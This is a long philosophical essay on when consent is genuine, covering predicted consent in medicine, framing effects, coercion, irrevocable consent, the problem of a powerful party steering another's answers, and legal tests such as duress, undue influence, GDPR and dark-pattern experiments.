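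Suppose a surgeon consults the machine about a patient who is awake in the next room. It predicts that he would agree to a second, minor procedure during his operation, so she performs it without asking him. He would have said yes, and he may be pleased with the result, but he can still complain that she made a decision that was his to make. If she had asked him, he could have refused, set conditions or taken a day to think, even if he would have done none of these.

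Enoch mentions a less serious example from Pallikkathayil that illustrates the same point. You want to borrow a book from the office of a colleague who is away. She would gladly lend it if you asked, but she would resent your taking it without asking. Her hypothetical yes is an answer to a request you have not made.

Even if a machine correctly predicts that your colleague wouldn't mind your not asking, you don't yet have her permission. If she has told you to take any book you like, you don't need to ask again, because she has already used her authority over her books. But if the machine only predicts that she *would* tell you this, she hasn't yet decided whether you may borrow the book or whether you may do so without asking.

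A predicted yes is a better justification when the stakes are very small and asking is difficult. Enoch credits Dougherty with the example of a passenger asleep on a train at the last stop. A stranger may touch her gently to wake her because she would almost certainly agree and he can't ask her until she is awake. The example doesn't justify a surgeon who relies on a prediction when he could have walked into the next room and asked.

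Being asked to consent can be a burden. Some patients find medical decisions frightening and would rather leave them to someone else. The encyclopedia discusses patients who tell their doctor to decide for them unless they ask to take over again. This spares them the questions but leaves them the final say, because they chose the arrangement and can end it.

Shalowitz and colleagues end their 2007 paper by asking whether patients care more about which decisions are made or about who makes them. Relatives seem to care a good deal about who decides. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient liked the idea of a preference predictor, but they wanted surrogates to control how doctors used it. The other five would not use one, because they had tried to do what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have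 chosen.

A predictor can also help people make their own decisions while they still can. Earp and colleagues report Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a personalised model could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* also considers how digital tools could help people choose, instead of only inferring what they want. If someone reads a draft carefully and approves it, doctors no longer have to rely on a prediction of what they would have said. People the model gets wrong also have a chance to say so.

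### Why a mugger wants a predictable victim

So far the question has been whether a forecast can replace a person's agreement when she hasn't given it. A defender of prediction might suggest, more modestly, that when someone does agree and everyone who knows her could have foreseen it, this shows that her consent is genuine. A yes that fits what we know about a person seems less likely to be a mistake or a passing impulse.

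Mugging shows that a predictable yes is not enough for genuine consent. Almost anyone with a knife at her throat will hand over her wallet, and the mugger relies on this. Suppose that a wallet is worth 100 to him, and that he counts the effort and risk of arrest as a loss of 20 per threat, whether or not it works. If the probability that his victim gives in is *p*, his average profit is 100*p* − 20, which is positive when *p* is greater than 0.2. He loses 10 per threat on average if one victim in ten gives in, and gains 75 if 95 in a hundred do.

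He therefore threatens her partly because he can predict that she will agree. He also has a motive to choose victims who frighten easily, to avoid people known for never giving in, and to make his threats as convincing as he can. Predictability doesn't make consent genuine. If it did, the most terrifying muggers would have the best claim to the wallets they took, and consent would be most doubtful when it came from someone who almost never gave in.

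Treating a predictable yes as suspicious would be just as wrong. Suppose a walker runs out of water on a hot day and a stranger offers him a bottle. He is at least as certain to accept as a mugging victim is to hand over her wallet, yet his consent is valid. This is still true if the stranger sells the water at a fair price. Carrying the bottles up the hill takes effort, so she can depend on enough people saying yes, just as the mugger does. Both profit from knowing what people will do, but a walker who refuses her offer is no worse off than before, whereas a victim who refuses the mugger gets stabbed.

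Genuine consent can also be unpredictable. A cautious man who agrees on a whim to let his niece dye his hair green may surprise everyone who knows him. If he understands what she is going to do and nobody has pushed him into agreeing, his agreement still gives her permission.

A defender of prediction could add that a yes counts only if we could also have predicted it without the threat. This correctly rules out the mugging victim's yes, since she would have kept her wallet if there had been no knife. But it replaces a forecast of what she will say with a claim about what she would say in different circumstances, and somebody has to choose those circumstances. The walker would probably have turned down the water if he hadn't been thirsty, but his consent is still valid.

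## Which changes a genuine yes must survive

The robustness test depends on which other circumstances we consider, such as the same request made in different words or on another day. A person's yes is robust relative to a set S of circumstances if she would also say yes in all of them. Under the test, a yes is genuine only if it is robust. A complete account of genuine consent in terms of robustness would also have to claim that every robust yes is genuine. Both versions require that she actually said yes, so a prediction that she would say yes doesn't count as consent.

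Whether a yes counts as genuine depends on which situations S contains. If S contains only the actual situation, every yes passes, including the mugging victim's. If it contains every possible situation, no yes passes, because anyone would refuse in some situation. Requiring a yes in only *most* members of S doesn't help. Suppose S contains ninety-nine wordings of the mugger's demand and one situation in which he has no knife. The victim says yes in 99 per cent of these situations, so the coerced yes still passes. We could give more weight to the situation without the knife, but we would need a reason to do so, and we would learn more about consent from that reason than from the percentage.

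### The same facts in different words

Rewording the same facts often changes whether people say yes, though we might expect a genuine yes to survive at least that. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients live after each treatment, and others read how many die.

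*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports how people chose between surgery and radiation when the same outcomes were described as survival or as deaths. In the survival version, 90 of every 100 people who have surgery live through the operation and the period just after it, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. All 100 live through radiation, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The mortality version gives the same outcomes as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Radiation was the choice of 18 per cent of the 247 people who read the survival version, compared with 44 per cent of the 336 who read the mortality version. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 per cent to nothing seems a bigger gain than raising immediate survival from 90 per cent to 100.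 The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

Surgery was chosen by 82 per cent of those who read about survival and 56 per cent of those who read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in every 100 would have chosen surgery after reading the survival version and radiation after reading the other. That is almost a third of those who chose surgery in the survival version. We cannot identify these people, because each person read only one version.

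Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that people do not validly consent if they would have answered differently had the same facts been described another way. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (Director, 2024) quotes his reasoning. Suppose a patient agrees to surgery when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate, but would have refused if told it had a 10 per cent death rate. Hanna thinks both descriptions are morally relevant, so she seems to have waived her right under one and kept it under the other. He finds it hard to believe that her actual answer settles the matter, since it depends on "something as trivial as how the question is asked".

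The paradox is weaker than it looks, because the patient said yes and was only disposed to say no to a question nobody asked. Hanna thinks such dispositions can matter. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, quotes the principle Hanna relies on, which is that someone's consent is insufficiently informed if she would refuse after hearing a more informative description. This is close to Dougherty's view about deal-breakers. But a 10 per cent death rate contains no more information than a 90 per cent survival rate, so Hanna needs another reason to count this patient's disposition against her consent.

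Gelinas denies that a patient's consent is invalid just because she is prone to reverse her choice. He allows that logically equivalent descriptions can differ in how easy they are to understand. If death rates regularly confused patients, and a doctor knew this, a death rate alone might not describe the operation adequately. The problem would then be the patient's confusion, and her tendency to reverse her choice would only be a sign of it.

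Director goes further, arguing that framing does not undermine consent in any setting. Hanna seems to assume that consent is void if it depends on an arbitrary influence that provides no information, but people validly agree to sex because of a new partner's cologne, and to plans with friends because they are in a good mood. Director also describes a furniture salesman who tells a customer that 90 per cent of his couches last more than five years, knowing that the customer would be less likely to buy if he heard that 10 per cent do not. The sale is clearly valid. Hanna could say that consent is void only when it depends on influences that *ought* not to affect the decision. Director replies that competent adults, like the man with the facial tattoo, have a right to be irrational.

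All this supports Director's view of ordinary purchases. But Director adds that doctors cannot avoid framing and should therefore choose the wording most likely to lead a patient to the treatment that best achieves what she wants. This gives doctors too much control over the decision. The patient is there to decide which treatment best achieves what she wants, and a surgeon who avoids the word "death" because he expects it to make her refuse has started deciding for her.

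### Chwang's test

In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang (2015) had already taken a middle position. He agrees that framing is harmless in shops, where consent doesn't have to be well informed either. Medicine is different because the stakes are high and patients cannot easily check what doctors tell them. Chwang thinks these reasons for informing patients are equally reasons to protect them from framing, since someone who cannot reason consistently about the facts is not much better off than someone who lacks them. Director objects that buying a house also involves high stakes and an expert seller. But doctors, unlike sellers, have a duty to help the other person decide.

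Chwang rejects three ways of dealing with framing effects. First, a doctor might say that the patient would have agreed if she had been immune to framing. Nobody can check this, and consent requires an actual yes, not a hypothetical one. Second, the doctor might give both the survival rate and the death rate, but patients may give more weight to whichever comes first. Third, the doctor might use a pie chart, but a patient whose eye goes to red may decide differently depending on whether red stands for death or survival.

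Chwang's own solution is to remove the framing effect, so that the patient says yes and would still say yes under any equivalent description. This is a robustness test in which S contains the equivalent descriptions of the treatment. It resembles the first idea he rejected, but the two can give different results. For example, a patient might say yes when told the survival rate and no if told the death rate, but settle on yes if she became perfectly consistent. She fails Chwang's test because she would not agree under every description herself, even though a more rational version of her would.

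Chwang suggests explaining framing to patients at length. He also cites a study in which the framing effect disappeared when people listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and the information that mattered most to them. Director is much more doubtful, and quotes Blumenthal-Barby's view that there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases cures them. Chwang allows that if the effect persists, a good-faith attempt to remove it may be enough for valid consent, even if different wording would have changed the patient's answer. This seems right, but it makes robustness under rewording a goal for doctors rather than a requirement for valid consent.

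Checking whether a yes survives rewording also fails to detect coercion. A mugger can say "give me your wallet and you'll live" or "keep your wallet and you'll die", and his victim will hand it over either way. Her yes survives rewording better than that of many patients choosing surgery. So a yes can survive every change in S and still be void. Chwang can accept this, because he does not offer his test as a replacement for the requirement that consent be uncoerced.

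### Adding more circumstances

Adding more circumstances to S to rule out consent given to a mugger quickly makes ordinary consent impossible. In *Framing the Default*, an experiment on how people respond to preselected options, 74.9 per cent of participants picked the cheaper of two medications when asked which to choose, and 58.4 per cent did when asked which to reject. Moods and weather affect choices too. A man who buys a bicycle on a sunny Saturday might not have bought it on a wet Monday, but his consent was still genuine.

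Some changes also turn the request into a different one. In *Consent and Concepts*, Hodges (2020) argues that consent is always relative to a set of alternatives, much as "John prefers Thai food" is incomplete until we know what he prefers it to. Enoch used a similar idea to explain third-party coercion. The walker agreed to buy water rather than stay thirsty. If he had not been thirsty, he would have been choosing between keeping his money and buying water he didn't need, and refusing then would be consistent with agreeing when thirsty.

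The mugger could try the same defence, but he created the danger of stabbing and has no right to take it as given. The woman selling water can take the walker's thirst as given because she did not cause it and does not owe him free water.

### Taking the interference away

This suggests a narrower S, containing the same situation without the interference. The person keeps her needs and values, but without the threat, lie or other influence that someone has used on her. The table applies both this version of the test and the rewording version to five cases. The numbers are illustrative probabilities of a yes. For the patient who hears a survival rate, they are the proportions who chose surgery in the lung-cancer experiment, treated as one person's chances.

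| Case | As things are | In other words | Without the interference | Is the yes valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mugging victim hands over her wallet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | No |
| A thirsty walker buys water | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 (there is none) | Yes |
| A patient hears a survival rate and agrees to surgery | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 or 0.56 | Disputed |
| A patient agrees because her surgeon lies about her insurance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | No |
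| Beth agrees to extra work after the dean hypnotises her | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 or 0.20 | Doubtful |

Taking away the interference gives clear and plausible results for the mugging, the walker and the lie. Rewording cannot tell these cases apart.

The patient who hears a survival rate is harder to classify. If the surgeon's wording is the interference, we have to imagine the request without it, but the surgeon must use some wording. The test gives 0.82 if we substitute a survival rate and 0.56 if we substitute a death rate. We can't use the test to decide which figure is right, because neither wording is free of influence.

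Whether Beth's yes survives depends on how much of the dean's influence we undo. If we only stop him from influencing her further, she still has the values he gave her and still agrees, but if we undo the hypnosis, she probably refuses. So we need a theory of which past influences matter before we can apply the test. If an artificial servant's makers gave it every desire it has, undoing their influence would leave no one who could agree or refuse.

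Whether an influence counts as interference is also a moral question. The player would refuse the steroid test if her coach hadn't threatened to drop her, but her consent is valid because he is entitled to drop her. So S should remove only influences that people are not entitled to use. To choose S, we must already know what people owe one another, which we also needed to know to distinguish threats from offers.

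Even then, the test can reject valid consent. Goodguy's contract with the bodyguard is valid, though he would never have made it without Badguy's threat. S therefore has to depend on who is relying on the yes. If Badguy claims Goodguy's money, we test the yes with the threat removed. If the bodyguard claims it, we leave the threat in place, because the bodyguard has given Goodguy everything he owes him.

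The test can also accept void consent. Suppose Nina would gladly lend her van to anyone in her street. A new neighbour doesn't know this and threatens to slash her tyres unless she lends it to him. She hands over the keys because she is frightened. Her yes passes the test because she would have agreed without the threat. But the neighbour cannot defend himself by pointing to the agreement she would have given freely, because he never asked for it and instead frightened her into agreeing.

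Nina's case shows that we need to know why a person said yes as well as what she would have said otherwise. A better condition is that her yes must not depend on the recipient's failure to give her something he owes her as she decides, such as freedom from threats or an honest answer. What she would have said if he had given it to her is usually good but not conclusive evidence of whether her yes meets this condition. She must also understand what he is going to do, because an innocent mix-up like Vincent's over the biopsy needle can void consent even when nobody has failed in a duty.

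### The manipulator who never acts

Nina's neighbour used a threat he didn't need, but someone might instead prepare to influence a person and never have to do it. In a 1969 paper on moral responsibility, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it if Jones seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so the man never steps in. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he does even though he could not have avoided doing it.

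Here is a similar case about consent. Paul wants to cut down a tree on Ruth's land. He has forged a letter from a tree surgeon saying that the tree is diseased, and he will show it to her if she hesitates. He knows it would convince her. But when he asks, Ruth says yes at once because she has wanted more light in her kitchen for years, so he never shows her the letter.

Ruth would have said yes even if the letter had never existed. But she would also have said yes if she had wanted to keep the tree, because Paul would then have deceived her. That kind of stability is undesirable, because if she has control over the tree, her answer should change when her wishes do. Paul's preparations would count as making her consent more secure under a test based only on stability.

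The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that this sort of control matters even when nobody interferes. He builds on Isaiah Berlin's point that a prisoner cannot make himself free by losing the desire to leave his cell. The door must be open whether or not he wants to go through it. Pettit adds that the prisoner cannot make himself free by charming the jailer into opening the door either, because he still depends on the jailer's goodwill. A free person must be able to choose any of her options, regardless of which one she prefers or which one other people want her to choose. Pettit calls this freedom as non-domination. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that respect likewise requires treating someone well now and being disposed to do so if circumstances change.

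By this standard, Paul does not respect Ruth's right to decide about her tree. He accepts her decision only because it is the one he wants. Flanigan holds that people can authorise an interaction only if they could have vetoed it. This view seems to go further and make Ruth's consent void, since Paul had arranged to get round her veto.

But it is hard to believe that Paul steals the wood. Ruth told him to take the tree, knew what he would do, and had her own reasons. Many people would tell a small lie if a friend refused them a favour. If that readiness were enough to void consent, it would void consent even to the favours they obtained honestly. Ruth's consent would also be void if the forged letter belonged to a neighbour Paul had never met.

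Possible interference does matter if it affects the decision. If Ruth knows that Paul takes revenge on people who refuse him, and agrees for that reason, her consent is void even if he never mentions revenge. His willingness to cheat could also be a deal-breaker, if Ruth would never let such a man onto her land. Her consent would then be void on Dougherty's original theory, but on the combined view defended earlier it would be void only if Paul had deceived her about his character to get her agreement. If she neither agreed out of fear nor would have refused because he is willing to cheat, Paul may cut down the tree, but Pettit's argument implies that Ruth can still resent having been at his mercy without knowing it.

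### McFadzean's three conditions

One recent formula includes both the absence of interference and a form of robustness. It comes from David McFadzean's Axio Project, which publishes its own papers on agency and the alignment of artificial agents. The language model ChatGPT 5.2 is a listed co-author of at least one of them, *The Axionic Injunction* (2025). A reader's study notes, *Adversarially Robust Consent (ARC)*, give the formula as follows. An agent consents to something if and only if:

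1. she authorises it;
2. nobody has interfered with her through deception, coercion, dependency, the collapse of her options or the distortion of her beliefs;
3. her authorisation is "counterfactually stable".

The third condition is that she would still endorse the authorisation if she were in the decision-maker's role, the interference were removed, and certain rules about evidence and responsibility applied. *Axionic Agency*, a glossary by the same reader, calls this stability under role reversal.

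The phrase "with the interference removed" in the third condition adds nothing to the second. The second condition already rules out consent wherever there was interference, so the third applies only when there is none to remove. It therefore cannot help with Beth's case. If the hypnosis counts as interference, the second condition is enough to void her consent. If it doesn't, the third condition leaves its effects in place.

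Role reversal adds a requirement, but it seems to be the wrong one. Suppose Anna lends her brother her car for a trip she thinks is foolish. In his place, she would not go and would not think it right to ask for the car. If the third condition depends on her own judgement in his position, her consent fails, though she has clearly given him permission. The notes describe the condition as a symmetry constraint, not a simulation of anyone's psychology, which suggests that it may concern what a suitably placed evaluator would endorse. But then it no longer tests whether Anna's own yes is stable.

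The rule about evidence is more useful because it requires the decision-maker to use the best truth-seeking methods available, which might catch a serious mistake that nobody caused. But if consent counted only when people already accepted everything they would accept after the best possible inquiry, the rule would invalidate the foolish but competent choices that consent is supposed to protect.

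The second condition also has problems. The glossary defines coercion as using a credible threat of harm to obtain compliance, and harm as reducing a person's future options without her consent. By these definitions, a coach who threatens to drop a player unless she takes a steroid test is coercing her, so her consent to the test would be void. The definitions include no baseline for what she is owed. The condition is also circular. It rules out consent where someone is responsible for a major, avoidable and *non-consensual* collapse of the person's options, so we must already know whether she consented to determine whether she consented.

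The formula separates the question of whether a person authorised something from the question of whether anyone interfered with her decision, which are easy to confuse. But its third condition works better as a way to look for hidden interference. If someone's answer changes whenever a particular adviser leaves the room, that is a reason to ask what the adviser has been doing.

### Changing one's mind

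S could also include other times. But a patient who agrees to surgery on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday may still have given genuine consent on Monday. People who change their minds don't usually take this to mean that their earlier consent wasn't genuine. *Consent as a compositional act*, which discusses the use of research data, explains that revoking consent ends it from then on but doesn't undo it for the past. If a volunteer leaves a study in June, the researchers must stop using her data, but she still consented to what they did with it in May.

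A yes therefore doesn't have to last, but it is harder to say whether a person can make it last by giving up in advance the right to withdraw it. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) begins with a video of a woman named Jessica who is about to swing into a canyon, falling a hundred metres. She is terrified, says she no longer wants to jump, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He promises not to, then pushes her and laughs. Earlier that day, Jessica had told him to push her if she couldn't bring herself to jump, and afterwards she was glad that he had.

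Sun argues that Clayton wronged Jessica because she had revoked her consent by the time he pushed. Counting the times at which she approved would favor Clayton, since she approved before and after and objected only while she was frightened.

Defenders of the opposing view cite Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he begged them to untie him, they were right to refuse. Dougherty argues that a present refusal normally overrides earlier consent, but not if the person is "out of her mind" when she refuses. He gives the example of a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, overwhelmed by pain and fear, asks the surgeon to stop. He thinks the surgeon may plausibly carry on, because those feelings have temporarily displaced her own preferences. But if Sirens with a subtler song calmly and permanently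 persuaded Odysseus to spend his life listening, his crew would have to let him go.

Sun thinks the surgeon violates the patient. In her example, a woman agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, then finds that she is too afraid to go through with it. If her partner continues, he rapes her, and her extreme fear makes it worse. Pain and fear are good reasons to withdraw consent, and people tend to underestimate them when they are calm. Sun also points out that acting on a doubtful yes is riskier than respecting a doubtful no. If Clayton wrongly leaves Jessica on the cliff, she misses a jump, but if he wrongly pushes her, he does something to her body that she has forbidden. It makes sense to set a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it.

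Sun considers the objection that Jessica's calm instructions expressed her autonomy better than her panic did, and that nobody could make plans if later moods always overrode earlier decisions. She accepts that the objection is serious if consent protects only autonomy, but argues that consent also protects bodily integrity. By this she means our experience of the body as the point where our inner life meets the rest of the world. Jessica at the cliff edge is the one whose body Clayton is about to push, and her earlier self had no authority to leave her without protection.

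Sun limits this argument to the body and to serious intrusions. Someone who gives away a painting can't demand it back just because she has changed her mind. The argument also allows ordinary surgery under anaesthetic. An unconscious patient can't withdraw her consent, but the surgeon isn't ignoring a refusal, because the patient hasn't made one. If a patient does wake and object halfway through, stopping at once could kill her, so respecting her refusal may mean closing the wound first. Odysseus's crew had a reason to keep him tied up that didn't depend on his earlier consent, since they would have drowned with him.

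Jessica's gladness afterwards supports Clayton in a different way. Chwang has defended such subsequent consent elsewhere. As Sun describes his view, consenting means taking the attitude that one will not press charges or demand compensation, and it doesn't matter whether a person takes this attitude before or after the act. Someone looking back may remember selectively, but Chwang answers that people looking forward can be just as selective, because they picture the future too optimistically.

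Sun doubts that a later attitude can make an earlier act consensual. Jessica can forgive Clayton, or decide that she has nothing to complain about. But when he pushed her, her only answer to his latest question was no, and he could not change that by betting that she would enjoy the fall. A wrongdoer can also arrange later approval, as the dean could by giving Beth values that make her grateful to him.

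## Checking consent when one side can steer the other

Arranged approval is part of a more general problem that AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar has raised. Suppose one person has a great deal of control over another and sincerely wants to respect her wishes. He has to learn them from some sign, such as a yes or a lack of complaints. But he can also control the sign, so he can get it whether or not he is respecting her wishes, and he may do so unintentionally.

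Kumar describes a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different surroundings. If she leaves the paints on the table, he will ask to paint, and if she leaves his boots by the door, he will ask to go to the park. She can let him do whatever he asks, but she settled what he would ask for when she tidied the room. Kumar wonders whether she can give him a meaningful choice at all.

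### Why good intentions are not enough

Adults can be in the child's position too. Suppose Tom thinks his elderly father, Walter, should sell his house and move in with him. Tom knows that Walter will agree if asked after a bad night and refuse if asked after lunch with friends. Tom has to ask at some point, and Walter will be in some mood when he does. The timing would be a matter of luck if Tom didn't know how these moods affected his father, but since he does, he is also choosing Walter's answer when he decides when to ask.

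Tom means well, so he won't lie to his father, Walter, or threaten him, but he still has to choose when to ask for Walter's consent. If he picks the moment when Walter will give the answer Tom thinks best, Tom is making the decision. He may do this without noticing. Agreement is more pleasant than quarreling, so over the years he may get into the habit of raising subjects when Walter is likely to give way. If he looks for other signs of consent, such as whether Walter seems relaxed, he may only learn how to relax him. Powerful people who dislike flattery have the same problem, because the flatterers around them learn to flatter less obviously.

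Tom should ask in a way that makes the answer depend on what Walter wants. Suppose that, after a bad night, Walter would say yes with a probability of 0.95 if he wanted to move and 0.90 if he would rather stay. A yes would then multiply the odds that he wants to move by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so Tom would learn almost nothing from it. Now suppose that Tom explains both options, gives Walter a week to talk to his friends and then asks, and that the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.20. Tom is less likely to get a yes, but a yes would multiply the odds by four. Kumar worries that someone with enough foresight can always arrange to ask after a bad night, when a yes sounds the same as one given after a week of discussion.

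The power to steer people has limits. Nobody predicts people perfectly, and Walter may be so attached to his house that he would refuse however Tom asked. Having that power also doesn't void the other person's consent by itself. Ruth's consent to the felling of her tree was valid even though Paul had a forged letter ready, because he never used it. But if Tom could have got a yes whatever Walter wanted, then even Tom has little evidence from the yes that Walter wanted to move.

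### Giving up some of the advantage

Kumar suspects that the only real solution may be to remove the difference in power, as far as possible, and make decisions jointly. Sometimes this would be a mistake, as with parents, who know more and can do more than their toddlers and would be neglecting them if they stopped using those advantages. But people can keep their abilities and still give up authority. For example, Tom can't stop knowing his father well, but he can make sure that Walter never needs his permission to stay where he is.

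People can also choose not to learn things. A mother who doesn't read her son's diary can't use it to win an argument with him. An institution such as a hospital can go further and fix the wording and timing of a request before it knows anything about the people it will ask. It then can't tailor the request to each person's weaknesses, though it could still pick a wording that works on most of them.

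Another answer is to give people recourse after they consent. Kumar thinks one round of questions followed by an act is too simple, because people need space to change their minds and to notice things they couldn't have foreseen. If Walter lets his house for six months instead of selling it, he can find out what living with Tom is like and go home if he hates it. Tom then has to keep his father contented for months, which is harder than getting him to agree on a bad morning. But recourse is useless once something irreversible has happened, and someone with great foresight can predict complaints as well as answers. Tom might know that Walter will never ask to go back because he hates being a nuisance. It would help if Walter could raise the matter with someone other than Tom.

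A more ambitious proposal is for the stronger party to build the best model he can of the weaker one and correct it whenever she surprises him. He then negotiates with an imagined version of her who has knowledge and power equal to his own. This could help him think of offers that serve her goals as well as his, but the real person has not agreed to anything. The added knowledge and power might also change what she wants. If Walter had Tom's energy and grasp of finance, he might want to keep the house, but that is no guide to what he wants at eighty. And only the stronger party can check whether the model is accurate.

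Steering someone without their consent is reasonable when they can't grasp the choice. A babysitter who distracts a toddler from a hot stove doesn't need his consent, and someone far cleverer than us might see dangers that we couldn't understand even if they were explained. Some people would accept steering whenever the stronger party is benevolent and knows much more, but as a general policy this replaces consent with trust in the stronger party's good will, and one purpose of consent is to spare people from having to rely on that.

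It would be better to ask people in advance how they want others to approach them about important decisions. Tom could influence his father's answer too, but he would have less power over it if he asked years before his father needed help.

### Threats, trust and advice in the law

These answers all depend on the stronger party's self-restraint, but the law can bring in outsiders. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) use the term "consent-protecting rules" for rules that judges and regulators develop to ensure that agreements are minimally voluntary, informed and competent. In contract law, these include the defences of duress and undue influence.

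Duress deals with threats. In *Barton v Armstrong*, an Australian case that reached the Privy Council in London in 1973, a company's former chairman had threatened to have its managing director killed. The director signed a deed buying the former chairman out on generous terms. He had business reasons for signing and might have done so without the threats, but the judges held that the deed did not bind him because the threats had contributed to his decision. They would presumably say the same about Nina, who handed over her van out of fear although she would gladly have lent it.

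Courts are stricter with people who complain of economic pressure. In English law, the pressure must be illegitimate, it must have caused the agreement, and the victim must have had no reasonable alternative. Pakistan International Airlines told a travel agency that depended on its tickets to give up a claim for unpaid commission or lose its supply. The UK Supreme Court upheld the agreement in 2021, because the airline was entitled to stop supplying tickets and believed in good faith that it didn't owe the money. So a court looking for duress needs to find a threat, usually a wrongful one, and Tom makes no threats when he waits for a bad night.

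Undue influence fits Tom's case better, because a court can presume it without knowing how he got his way. In English law, the presumption arises if one person placed trust and confidence in another and then entered into a transaction with him that calls for an explanation. If Walter relied on Tom to manage his affairs and gave him the house, Tom would have to show that his father had decided freely. This is a sensible response to Kumar's problem, because Walter may never have noticed what Tom was doing, but a judge can see that he trusted Tom and gave away his home. But the rule doesn't cover someone who steers people into transactions that look ordinary, and it casts doubt on some gifts made out of affection.

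The usual way to show that the decision was free is to prove that the person had independent advice. The House of Lords set out the requirements in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), which concerned wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' business debts. A bank that relies on a wife's consent may lose its security if it ignores the risk that her husband pressed or misled her. To protect itself, the bank can require confirmation from a solicitor who has met her without her husband present. The solicitor has to explain the documents and how serious the risks are, tell her that she has a choice, and ask whether she wants to go ahead.

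The meeting takes the wife out of her husband's presence and gives her a source of information he doesn't control, but it may not free her from his influence. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, accepted that someone can fully understand a transaction and still act under another person's influence. The judges let the same solicitor act for the husband or the bank too, unless there was a conflict of interest, because separate lawyers would cost more. Once the solicitor has confirmed he gave the advice, the bank can normally rely on her signature. In Kiener's terms, the bank has done what it reasonably could, even though her husband may have known all along that she would sit through the meeting and then sign.

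### Consent that people are free to withhold

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets conditions that consent must meet even if no one has complained about a particular threat or relationship. Where a company relies on consent to use personal data, the consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The company may not infer consent from silence, and people can withdraw it at any time. In deciding whether consent is free, courts must also consider whether the company made its service conditional on permission to use data that the service doesn't need.

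These rules concern the choice that the company offers, so a regulator can apply them without finding out what anyone was thinking. Levinson and Pozen cite a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may also consider Meta's market dominance when deciding whether its users' consent is freely given. Dominance doesn't void consent by itself, but it makes refusing harder when people have no alternative.

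A company can still design the page on which people choose. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes an experiment by Nouwens and colleagues on the notices companies use to ask website visitors for their data. Blocking the page until people answered made no difference to consent. But removing the "reject all" button from the first screen, which made refusing take more effort, raised consent by more than 20 percentage points.

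### Who notices the pressure

American police conduct most searches with the consent of the person searched. If that person later objects, a judge must decide whether the consent was voluntary, which depends on whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested whether onlookers can judge this. They invited 209 people to a laboratory and asked each to unlock their phone and hand it to an experimenter, who would search it in another room. They asked a separate group whether a reasonable person would agree to this.

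IFEX, a network of organisations that defend free expression, summarises the results of two studies. In the first, 97 per cent of the people whom the experimenter asked for their phones handed them over, while 86 per cent of the onlookers predicted that a reasonable person would refuse. In the second, the figures were 90 and 88 per cent. The second study also tested a common proposal for reform, telling people that they may say no. This didn't significantly reduce compliance or make people feel freer to refuse.

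Sommers and Bohns explain this by arguing that people comply for social reasons, not because they don't know their rights. They point out that motorists agree to searches about as often after police start telling them they can refuse as before. Knowing you can say no doesn't make it less awkward to say it to someone standing in front of you with his hand out. On this view, the most useful part of the *Etridge* procedure may be that the solicitor sees the wife alone, rather than what he explains to her.

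A compliance rate of 97 per cent does not prove that the participants lacked a free choice. Almost every thirsty walker would freely buy water, and these volunteers may have trusted a university researcher more than they would trust a police officer. The experiment is better evidence about the onlookers, who were badly wrong about what people would do and thought they would feel freer to refuse than the people in the room felt. A judge assessing consent is also an onlooker. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) later tested different kinds of search and different groups of people, and the bias persisted. Onlookers still couldn't predict the compliance rate when they could earn a bonus for a correct guess. The people who had faced the request said they had complied more mindlessly than the onlookers expected.

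### Measuring how far a website steers people

When a company asks thousands of people the same question, researchers can measure the steering without relying on anyone's impressions. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz studied "dark patterns", website designs that confuse people or wear them down until they agree to something. The researchers told a representative sample of American consumers that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and randomly varied how hard it was to decline. The control group could simply accept or decline. A mild design recommended the plan and added extra steps for people who declined. An aggressive design also made them sit through pages about identity theft. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed that their own money was at stake, though nobody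 was charged and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

According to slides that Strahilevitz presented to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), 11 per cent of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26 per cent of those who saw the mild design and 42 per cent of those who saw the aggressive one. If we count people who quit the experiment early as declining, the last two figures fall to 25 and 37 per cent.

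The control group allows a rough version of the test that removes interference. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 31 in every 100 people shown the aggressive design accepted the plan but would have declined it under the plain one. That is about three quarters of those who accepted, or about 70 per cent if people who dropped out are counted as declining. We can't tell which people they were, so the experiment doesn't show whose consent was void, but it does show that a yes on that page was very weak evidence of wanting the plan. A company could end up with such a page unintentionally, as with the automatically selected prompts discussed earlier.

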